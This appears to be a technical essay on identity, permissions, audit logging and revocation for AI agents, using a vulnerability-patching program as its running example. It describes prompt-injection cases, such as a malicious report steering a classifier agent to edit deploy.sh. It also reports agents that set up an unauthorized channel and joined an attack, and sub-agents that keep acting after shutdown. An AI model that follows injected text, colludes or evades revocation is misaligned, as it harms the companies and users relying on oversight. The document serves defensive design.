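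Relying on a name is risky because the agent behind it can change. The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, calls one such risk "identity drift", according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. This happens when an agent's capabilities grow while its trust and authorization levels stay the same. If a developer gives the patcher a tool for sending email, for example, its name and every permission that depends on that name stay the same. Kantara had planned to extend its existing framework for identity risks to agents but decided they needed their own. Agents can last for seconds or indefinitely, have no fixed location, and are easy to copy in large numbers.

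Booth and colleagues also asked whether to tie identities to particular hardware. Thornton's *NIST NCCoE Public Comment* (2026) describes a system that gives each device its own identity when agents work across several machines. Device identities can distinguish agents on two different laptops, but not four agents that share one process on the same laptop.

Most of the disagreement over fixed and short-lived identities disappears if an agent keeps the same name while its permissions expire. NIST took roughly this position in August, recommending a unique identifier for each agent and credentials as short-lived as the agent. The OpenID Foundation group would grant permissions only when an agent needs them and let them expire when the task ends, while logs record which agent had them and on whose behalf. This keeps the history a lasting name provides without leaving an idle agent with broad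 access.

The questions are still open. NIST has published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis, according to the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The NCCoE is the NIST center that runs the project, and "SI" stands for super intelligence.)

### What the configuration hash detects and misses

The OpenID Foundation group argues that an agent's identity should include its behavioral configuration as well as its software. Two agents that use the same model with different prompts may behave in fundamentally different ways, and existing identity frameworks can't represent the difference. Agentic JWT's checksum is an attempt to do so, and Goswami's rules for it can be tested against particular changes to the patcher:

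| Change | Does the hash change? | Possible effect on behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, the randomness setting, rises from 0.0 to 0.1 | Yes | Usually small |
| A developer renames a variable in a tool whose code the hash covers | Yes | None |
| A developer rewrites a tool's code, under the default setting | No | Large |
| A developer rewrites a function that the tool calls | No | Large |
| An item in the prompt's nested list loses its indentation | No | Small to large |
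| The agent reads a web page or saves a note to its memory | No | Large |
| The provider updates the model behind the same name | No | Small to large |
| The agent starts working for Bob instead of Alice | No | Different permissions should apply |

The temperature change is a false alarm for most purposes. It makes the model's choice of words slightly less predictable, but no sensible policy would let the patcher write at 0.0 and forbid it at 0.1. In the draft's sample code, even writing the setting as 0 instead of 0.0 produces a different hash. The developer then has to register the patcher again, which Goswami suggests automating as part of deployment. Automation makes false alarms easy to handle, but an automatic registration shows only that the change passed the company's ordinary code review.

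Changes that the hash misses matter more. Because the hash leaves out tools' code by default, a developer, or an attacker with access to the code, could rewrite the patcher's `create_patch` tool to modify any file, and the patcher's identity would stay the same. The optional setting that includes code only partly fixes this, because the sample implementation reads the tool's own function but not the functions or libraries it uses.

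The indentation case arises because the draft strips the spaces from the start of every line of a prompt before hashing it. Suppose the patcher's prompt lists permitted actions, and an indented list under one of them gives the actions that need a person's approval. Moving "merge the patch" to the left could turn it from an action that needs approval into one that the patcher may take freely, without changing the hash.

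Retrieved text and memory are also outside the hash. A patcher whose memory contains a false note that Alice approves all urgent changes has the same hash as one with an empty memory. Including this material wouldn't help, because the hash would change with every message and never match the registered value. Tracking where data came from is a better way to address this problem.

When a provider updates a model, every agent that uses it can change at the same time. The sample configuration names a dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and providers normally keep dated versions fixed. But many developers use a general model name, which the provider can later point to a newer model. A company that runs its own model could add a hash of the model's files to the configuration, but a company that uses a hosted model has to trust the provider.

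The hash therefore helps determine whether an agent has a reviewed configuration, provided that the software reports it accurately. It is much weaker evidence that the agent will behave as it did during the review. It also doesn't settle whether an updated agent is the same agent, a question the OpenID Foundation group lists as unresolved.

Code signing offers a way to separate the two. An updated file has a new hash, but its signature still identifies the same publisher. The OpenID Foundation group cites Microsoft's code signing as a precedent for trust in agents. For the patcher, the authorization server would accept any version that the company's security team has signed. The team could approve a temperature change in seconds and spend a week reviewing a new tool.

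### Copies that serve different users

Suppose Alice and Bob each run the patching program. Alice may change the `web-shop` and `payroll` repositories, while Bob may change only `web-shop`. The two patchers have the same name and configuration, so their hashes match, but the service should let only Alice's patcher change `payroll`.

Goswami's draft doesn't give the service enough information to do this. The token's `sub` field names the agent, but neither the token nor the request for it has a field for the user. This omission is surprising because the threats listed in the draft include being unable to prove which user's intent led to an action. The workload approach does better because its access token names both Alice and the program.

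The draft also makes it difficult to give each copy its own key. The authorization server stores one public key with each registration. Registering Bob's copy with a new key would fail, because its configuration hash is already on file and the server rejects duplicates. The developer can instead give both copies the same private key or register Bob's copy under a different name. Because of the same rule, if the key leaks, the developer can't register a replacement without changing something in the patcher's configuration.

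The first threat Goswami lists is a malicious agent that copies a legitimate agent's identifier, prompt and tools, and so has the same hash. The draft names checksum verification as one of two defenses, but it can't detect the copy because the hashes match. Only something outside the configuration, such as the private key, could distinguish the two agents, and honest copies may already share that key.

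NIST's August recommendation, to bind an agent's identifier to the user or system operating it, would distinguish Alice's patcher from Bob's. It is harder to apply when one agent serves a group. The OpenID Foundation group gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel with twelve members who have different permissions. Existing frameworks have no way to represent this. There are two obvious rules:

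permissions = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ P₁₂ (only what every member may do)

permissions = P₁ ∪ P₂ ∪ … ∪ P₁₂ (whatever any member may do)

If Alice and Bob were the only members, the first rule would limit the agent to `web-shop`, and the second would let Bob change `payroll` by asking the agent. The first is safer, but adding a member with few permissions, such as an intern, can make the agent useless. A company could instead apply the permissions of whoever made the latest request. But the agent has read everyone else's messages, so Bob could still write something that influences how it carries out Alice's request.

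### Sub-agents created during a task

Suppose the supervisor finds a type of vulnerability that none of its agents can handle, so it writes a prompt for a new specialist. Under Agentic JWT, someone with an administrator's authority has to register the specialist. Goswami suggests automating registration through the deployment pipeline or an MCP connection to the authorization server. The pipeline can't register a prompt written after the program was deployed. An MCP connection could work, but if the supervisor can use it freely, a manipulated supervisor can create identities too.

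In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the developer writes a specification in advance that sets which types of sub-agents the program may create, how many, how many levels deep and with what permissions. The orchestrator can propose a new agent, but a separate component with fixed rules checks the proposal against the specification. If the proposal passes, the new agent gets its own identity, distinct from those of its user, its model and its parent. The orchestrator can't change the specification to loosen its own limits.

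Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 25 times on each of three sample applications. They deliberately introduced a fault by giving every agent descriptions of all the tools, including those it had no permission to use. The agents attempted 56, 45 and 86 forbidden actions in the three applications, and the prototype carried out none of them. They don't present this as a security evaluation. The prototype runs as a single process, so malicious code inside it might be able to bypass the checks.

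### Whether a sub-agent may have more permissions than its parent

The OpenID Foundation group wants permissions to shrink with each delegation, so that no sub-agent has broader authority than its parent. A manipulated parent then gains nothing by creating a sub-agent, since it could already do everything the sub-agent can. The drawback is that the parent needs permissions its own job doesn't require, as it does under the similar rule in Zou and colleagues' Agent Kernel.

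Luo and Leon-Garcia's design avoids this by making the developer's specification, rather than the parent's permissions, the upper limit. In their sample specification, a coordinator can create up to three researchers. The researchers have a tool for fetching web pages that the coordinator lacks. The coordinator keeps fewer permissions, but manipulative text could lead it to use a researcher for something it can't do itself, which is the confused deputy problem again.

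The choice depends on which agent is more exposed. If the parent reads text from outsiders, its children should have no more authority than it does. If the parent reads only the user's request and short answers from a fixed list, the developer's specification is probably the better limit, because the parent then doesn't have to hold permissions it doesn't need.

In its comments to NIST, SpruceID, a maker of open-source identity software, proposed that an agent needing more than its current permissions send a request to a person or to another authorized agent. The request has to make sense to someone who reviews it later without having followed the task. Approval by another agent is riskier, since a persuasive request could mislead that agent as well.

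### Hundreds of agents from one template

If 300 vulnerability reports arrive at once, the supervisor might create a classifier for each. Whether Agentic JWT treats them as one agent depends on which text it hashes, and the draft is inconsistent about this. Goswami describes the hashed text in one place as the complete system prompt that the model receives and in another as a prompt template. If the hash covers only the template, all 300 classifiers share a name, a hash and a private key. If it covers the complete prompt and each prompt contains a different report number, the program needs 300 registrations.

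A shared identity is convenient and is enough to keep every classifier from writing to the repository, but not to limit each classifier to one report. The service that holds the reports can cap total reads at 300, but it can't distinguish each classifier reading one report from a single manipulated classifier reading 200.

An incident at OpenAI shows that copies don't always act alike. Biometric Update, citing an investigation by the AI evaluation organization METR, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation during cybersecurity tests. They set up an unauthorized communication channel, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A single identity shared by all the agents could not have distinguished those that took part in the attack from the rest.

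Giving each instance its own identity solves this problem if something other than the instance assigns that identity. For short-lived agents, it could simply be the registered name followed by a number, such as `classifier/217`, with a key that exists only while that instance runs. Policies could then apply to the name, while budgets and records of untrusted input apply to each numbered instance.

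Limits on creating agents also have to cover the whole program. If each agent may create ten sub-agents and the chain may be three levels deep, the program can still create 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 sub-agents. Luo and Leon-Garcia's sample specification therefore also limits the whole application to $1 in costs, 180 seconds and 40 calls to a language model.

### One model in several roles

Some programs keep one conversation and tell the model to act first as the classifier and then as the patcher, instead of creating separate agents. Everything the model reads in either role is in the same context window, the text it can use to produce its next response.

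Companies already have a comparable arrangement for people. Under role-based access control, an employee can switch between roles with different permissions but remains one subject, even if the system forbids using two conflicting roles in one session. Luo and Leon-Garcia similarly treat prompts and memory as part of an agent's internal configuration, not as separate parts of the application.

The roles can still have different permissions if the program's code controls the switch between them. The code could offer only the report-reading tool during the first role and only the patching tool during the second, with a separate token for each. If the model switches roles by announcing the change, the distinction provides no security, because injected text can lead the model to announce that it is now the patcher.

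Even a switch controlled by code doesn't remove what the model has already read. If the classifier role reads a malicious report, the report is still in the context when the patcher role begins, and a system like FIDES would label the patcher's requests untrusted from the start. It would be safer for the model to finish patching, lose its permission to write, and only then read reports from outsiders. It would also have to lose any permission to send data out, in case it had seen secrets while patching.

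Within one context window, a program can safely revoke a model's write permission, but it can't safely restore it after the model has read untrusted text. A program that has to classify untrusted reports and then write patches therefore needs two conversations. The same model can handle both, as long as only values from a fixed list pass from the first conversation to the second.

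## What separate identities cost and what they add to audit and revocation

Splitting the classifier and the patcher into two conversations gives a company two agents to register, monitor and eventually shut down. If each has its own identity, the company also has more credentials to manage, but it can find out which agent did what and disable one without stopping the rest. Whether that is worth the extra work depends on the agent.

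### One patching run in two logs

Suppose Alice starts the patching program, one public vulnerability report contains injected text, and no attacker can run code in the process. An investigator later collects the logs from the code-hosting service and the vulnerability database.

| Time | What happened | Log with a shared credential | Log with separate identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Planner reads the package list | Patching program: read, allowed | Planner: read, allowed |
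| 10:01 | Classifier reads report 217 | Patching program: read, allowed | Classifier: read, allowed |
| 10:02 | Classifier follows injected text and tries to change `deploy.sh` | Patching program: write, allowed | Classifier: write, refused |
| 10:04 | Patcher updates `requirements.txt`, as Alice approved | Patching program: write, allowed | Patcher: write, allowed |
| 10:05 | Patcher changes `login.py` because of the classifier's summary | Patching program: write, allowed | Patcher: write, allowed |

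With the shared credential, the investigator finds three successful writes, each of which could have come from any of four agents. With separate identities, the investigator can trace the refused write to the classifier, and the report it read a minute earlier is an obvious thing to check. But the investigator can't tell the repair that Alice approved from the harmful change to `login.py` using either log.

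According to *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, an audit should show who requested the action, which agent planned it, which agent executed it, which tool it used, under whose authority, and against which constraints. A separate identity shows only which agent executed the action. The token must also name Alice as the requester and record the delegation to show the chain of authority.

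A company can get some of this with less work by having the agent framework add a plain label, such as "classifier", to each request and having the outside service log it. As long as nobody has tampered with the process, the label is as accurate as a signed name. But it wouldn't have stopped the write to `deploy.sh`, and an administrator couldn't revoke it.

### Why the agent acted

*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that investigators ask different questions about the same action, such as which policy led an agent to choose a tool and where a reservation number in the request came from. For the change to `login.py`, they might ask why the patcher wrote anything and where it got the file name. The answers are in the agent's history of messages and tool results, which the code-hosting service never receives.

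Signed records of delegation don't fully replace that history. In *HDP*, each signed entry includes a summary of what the agent did, but a manipulated agent can misstate its purpose there, which the protocol can't detect. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a related "attribution gap", in which every agent in a chain has a valid identity but nobody can connect the final action to a task that a person authorized.

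*Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026) measured how much linked records help investigators find the agent responsible for an incident. The score falls when an investigator misses a responsible agent or blames an innocent one. Across 15 combinations of communication protocol and type of risk, investigators averaged 29.7% with the protocols' own records and 95.5% with records that also tracked how information passed between agents and what resulted. A large gain is unsurprising because the added records contain the links that investigators had to find, but the low starting score suggests that ordinary records are a poor basis for an investigation.

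Developers usually have to build a complete, tamper-evident audit trail themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi found that LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and MCP's authorization rules don't provide one by default.

### Disabling one agent while the others continue

If the classifier and the patcher share a credential, an administrator who suspects the classifier can revoke the credential or end the process, but either step also stops the patcher. Both methods are common. According to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*, 49% of organizations in a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, control agents by disabling identities or revoking tokens, and 42% by shutting down the environment where the agent runs.

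With separate identities, the administrator can disable only the classifier:

1. Tell the authorization server to issue it no more tokens.
2. Cancel its existing tokens or wait for them to expire.
3. Stop any calls it has already started.
4. Withdraw any authority it has passed to other agents.
5. Confirm that every service has applied the change.

*Optional Traps* (2026) shows the advantage of separate identities on a small scale. Agents with individually signed identities attacked a gateway, which planted a fake credential as bait and cut off any agent that used it. In one test, the gateway cut off three agents within a minute of serving the bait and refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept their access. In another test, it cut off a legitimate agent that already had the right key but used the bait instead. If the agents had shared one credential, cutting off that agent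 would have cut off all of them.

### Tokens already issued

Unless the outside service checks with the authorization server, a disabled agent can keep using its token until it expires. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, expresses the risk as a simple product:

maximum calls after revocation = calls per second × token lifetime in seconds

If the classifier makes two calls per second, a 300-second token allows up to 600 more calls and a one-hour token up to 7,200. Agentic JWT relies on expiry by default, according to *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), so its short token lifetime matters a great deal.

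Parakhin proposes limiting each credential by number of calls instead of by time. If an agent has to renew its credential after every 50 calls, it can make at most 50 after revocation, however fast it works. In a simulation with fast agents, this reduced unauthorized calls from 6,000 to 50, which follows from the formulas. The limit applies to each credential, so four disabled agents could still make 200 calls. Something outside the agents also has to count the calls.

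### Calls in progress

Revoking a token may not stop a call that a service has already accepted. Canceling the call in the agent framework may not stop it either. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. In each, at least one type of tool call still took effect after the framework reported the cancellation.

Whether a tool stopped cleanly depended on how the developer had written it. Python tools designed to be interrupted stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but tools running on a separate thread did not. CrewAI reported a timeout only after the late call had finished and taken effect, while OpenAI's Agents SDK didn't allow a timeout on a tool that it couldn't interrupt.

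Khan's remedy is a gate outside the framework that must approve each action just before it takes effect. It added about a millisecond per write and blocked all the failures in the tests, but only for actions that passed through it. If each agent had its own identity, such a gate could block the classifier's pending calls and still allow the patcher's.

### Sub-agents with delegated authority

Disabling an orchestrator doesn't automatically disable the agents it has delegated work to. In one experiment, five agents using GPT-4o-mini kept working after Deochake shut down their orchestrator. With ordinary one-hour OAuth tokens, they made 175 more tool calls in about 45 seconds, and the tokens were still valid for nearly an hour.

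Deochake proposes that a parent agent regularly sign a short message, called a heartbeat, which its sub-agents must attach to their requests. When the parent stops, the last heartbeat soon expires and services refuse the sub-agents' requests. In the same experiment, the agents made 48 calls in the first 12 seconds and none after that. In a hierarchy of 49 agents, shutting down the top one cut off the other 48 within 16 seconds. The method added 0.71% to the test tasks' total time.

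To disable one sub-agent, the parent stops sending it heartbeats. But the heartbeat is identical for all of the parent's sub-agents. If two of them, say a classifier and a patcher, share memory, malicious code in the disabled classifier could copy the patcher's heartbeat and keep running under the classifier's identity.

Work can also outlast the whole process. Suppose the patcher has scheduled a merge for midnight, and an administrator revokes its token and ends the process at 11 p.m. The code-hosting service may still carry out the merge. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose that each service block further actions under the old authority and report on work it has already accepted. If a report is missing, the result is "indeterminate", and the administrator can't assume that the work has stopped.

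An agent may also have authority from two people. If Alice withdraws her consent, a patcher that also works for Bob should stop her tasks and continue his. Shutting it down would interrupt Bob's work, while leaving it unchanged might let it keep using Alice's permissions. Zhu and Wang's protocol would let it continue only after explicitly switching each remaining task to Bob's authority. *VERA* (2026) addresses the same problem for sub-agents with several parents, and notes that OAuth can revoke a token but not just the authority that came from one parent. *AgentCap* (2026) checks every delegation in the chain for revocation on each request, without reusing earlier results.

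### When a revocation reaches only some gateways

Companies often put gateways in front of their tools, and each gateway may keep its own copy of an agent's permissions. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens when a revocation doesn't reach all of them. They divide revocation into six stages:

- C0: The issuer records the revocation.
- C1: The issuer's system queues a message about it.
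- C2: A receiver acknowledges the message.
- C3: The receiver stores it.
- C4: Every gateway applies it and confirms this.
- C5: No call that the revocation should block takes effect during a set period.

The researchers used 16 cloud machines, including eight gateways and two receivers. Each receiver passed revocations to four gateways. In every trial, they revoked an agent's access and then sent 225 calls to change files or database records. They ran 30 rounds, each with normal delivery, a fault that blocked only the connection from one receiver to its four gateways, and a recovery. They then repeated the experiment on a newly built set of machines.

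The gateways refused every call during normal delivery and after recovery. During the fault, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect in every round, although the receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation. The percentage doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice, because the researchers chose which gateways to cut off. But the experiment is good evidence that an administrator can receive every sign of success through C3 while an agent still has access.

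Liu and colleagues also tested an existing agent that chose its own next steps, using gpt-4.1-mini on ten tasks, each run twice. They revoked its access after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateway, the gateway refused all 31 later calls. When it didn't, the agent made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes.

A second delivery route for revocations can reduce unauthorized calls, but it requires more messages. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of revocations suppressed, direct delivery with a separate repair route allowed 0.9 unauthorized calls per gateway, compared with 50.5 when gateways checked a central log. It needed eight messages per gateway instead of six. With 50% suppressed, it needed 9.5, which exceeded the limit the researchers had set in advance.

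Separate identities don't fix this problem, since a message that disables only the classifier still has to reach the same gateways. But they limit what a disabled agent can do through a gateway that missed the message. Short-lived tokens also help, because a gateway can check an expiry time without receiving a message.

### Registering 300 agents instead of 50

A company with 50 applications, each with six continuously active agents, needs 50 × 6 = 300 registrations instead of 50 if every agent has a separate identity. If tokens last 300 seconds, each identity needs 3,600 ÷ 300 = 12 tokens an hour for each audience (outside service).

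| | One identity per application | One identity per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 50 | 300 |
| Tokens an hour, one audience | 600 | 3,600 |
| Tokens an hour, three audiences | 1,800 | 10,800 |

Issuing these 10,800 tokens an hour means issuing three per second, which is a light load for a server. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 5.4 microseconds per token exchange and 2.6 microseconds per access decision on a laptop, excluding network delays. An hour's tokens would therefore take about 0.06 seconds of computing time to issue. Even at 20 milliseconds each, they would take 216 seconds. The 4.3% that Goswami reports for an intent token hardly matters at this scale, although separate containers would need additional memory and start-up time.

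Staff time is the larger expense. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), which covers the same CSA survey as ITPro, reports that 43% of organizations need one to ten days of engineering work to set up authentication and credentials for a typical agent. At that rate, the 250 extra registrations would take 250 to 2,500 days, but this is probably far too high because agents in the same program can share most of the setup. If a template reduced each registration to 15 minutes, all 250 would take about 63 hours.

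Registrations also need maintenance. If developers change each agent's prompt once a month, Agentic JWT requires 300 new registrations a month, while a workload identity requires none. Someone also has to remove the identities of agents no longer in use. Only 21% of organizations have a formal process for this, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*.

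Automation could remove much of this work. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a broker that gives each agent an identity and a token for its task when the orchestrator creates the agent. The broker rejects permissions beyond the application's maximum, so an administrator could approve 50 maximums instead of 300 agents. In a shared process, that maximum would be the only firm limit.

Fifty applications is plausible for a large company. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports that 400 security leaders were involved in an average of 22 agent projects each, with many agents per project. At six agents per project, 22 projects would require 132 registrations.

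### How many organizations can list and trace their agents

Many companies don't yet have a complete list of their agents. In a survey for the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance found that 21% of organizations keep a real-time registry of agents, 32% have records that are not real-time, and 8% have no registry. It also found that only 28% can reliably trace agents' actions to a person or system in all their environments.

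Other surveys found similar gaps. SC Media's *Loss of control* reports that 47% of 306 security executives surveyed by Okta are confident they can identify every agent. Zorz's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports that 49% of organizations can audit every agent action, while 70% let agents act without human approval.

Estimates of credential sharing vary more widely. The CSA survey of 228 professionals, which allowed multiple answers, found that 43% of organizations use shared or generic service accounts for agents and 36% give agents dedicated identities. Okta found that 21% rely on shared credentials or service accounts with broad permissions.

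Companies that sell identity products, including Okta, Strata and Aembit, ran or sponsored several of these surveys, so the surveys aren't independent evidence that customers need such products. They also rely on what organizations report about themselves. In the survey that The Paypers covers, 68% of respondents were confident that they could monitor their agents, yet 82% had discovered agents they didn't know about.

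The survey results are a reason to improve tracking, but also a reason not to start with an identity for every sub-agent. A company that can't list its 50 applications is unlikely to keep 300 agent registrations accurate. None of these surveys compares how long investigations take with and without separate identities, and that comparison would be more direct evidence of the value of separate identities.

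### Grouping agents with equal permissions

A company can reduce the number of registrations by having agents with the same permissions share an identity. Suppose each of the 50 applications has a supervisor, a planner, a patcher and three classifiers for different types of report. The classifiers all need only `vulnerability:read`, so the three in each application can share an identity without gaining any permissions. This reduces the total from 300 registrations to 200. The supervisor doesn't use any outside service, so it may not need a registration, which would leave 150.

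Fewer identities also mean fewer rules for administrators to get wrong. *AgentCap* similarly sets delegation rules by agent type, specifying which types may delegate to which others. Some older services can't use finer identities anyway. *CAPMAS* (2026) observes that they expect a single identity in each token, so a request involving several agents must use one identity or fail.

If one of the three classifiers malfunctions, the log doesn't show which one, and disabling their shared identity stops all three. *HANSARD* (2026) describes a more serious problem, "attribution laundering", in which a harmful act is spread over so many interchangeable agents that no single agent's contribution seems to have made a difference. A shared identity would make such an act even harder to reconstruct. Revocation may also be slower because, as Parakhin notes, every copy of a shared permission remains usable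 until the system invalidates it.

Agents with the same permissions may also carry different risks. If two agents need only `repo:read` but one also reads messages from outsiders, that one is much more likely to receive injected text. It should have its own identity so that the company can disable it quickly or watch it more closely. Any agent that can change code, spend money or send data outside the company should also have its own identity, because an investigator will need to know which agent acted.

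Numbered identities such as `classifier/217` are a compromise for low-risk agents that do the same job. The company registers the group once, but an administrator can still disable one copy at a time. Each copy still needs its own token, though issuing a token takes less work than registering an agent.
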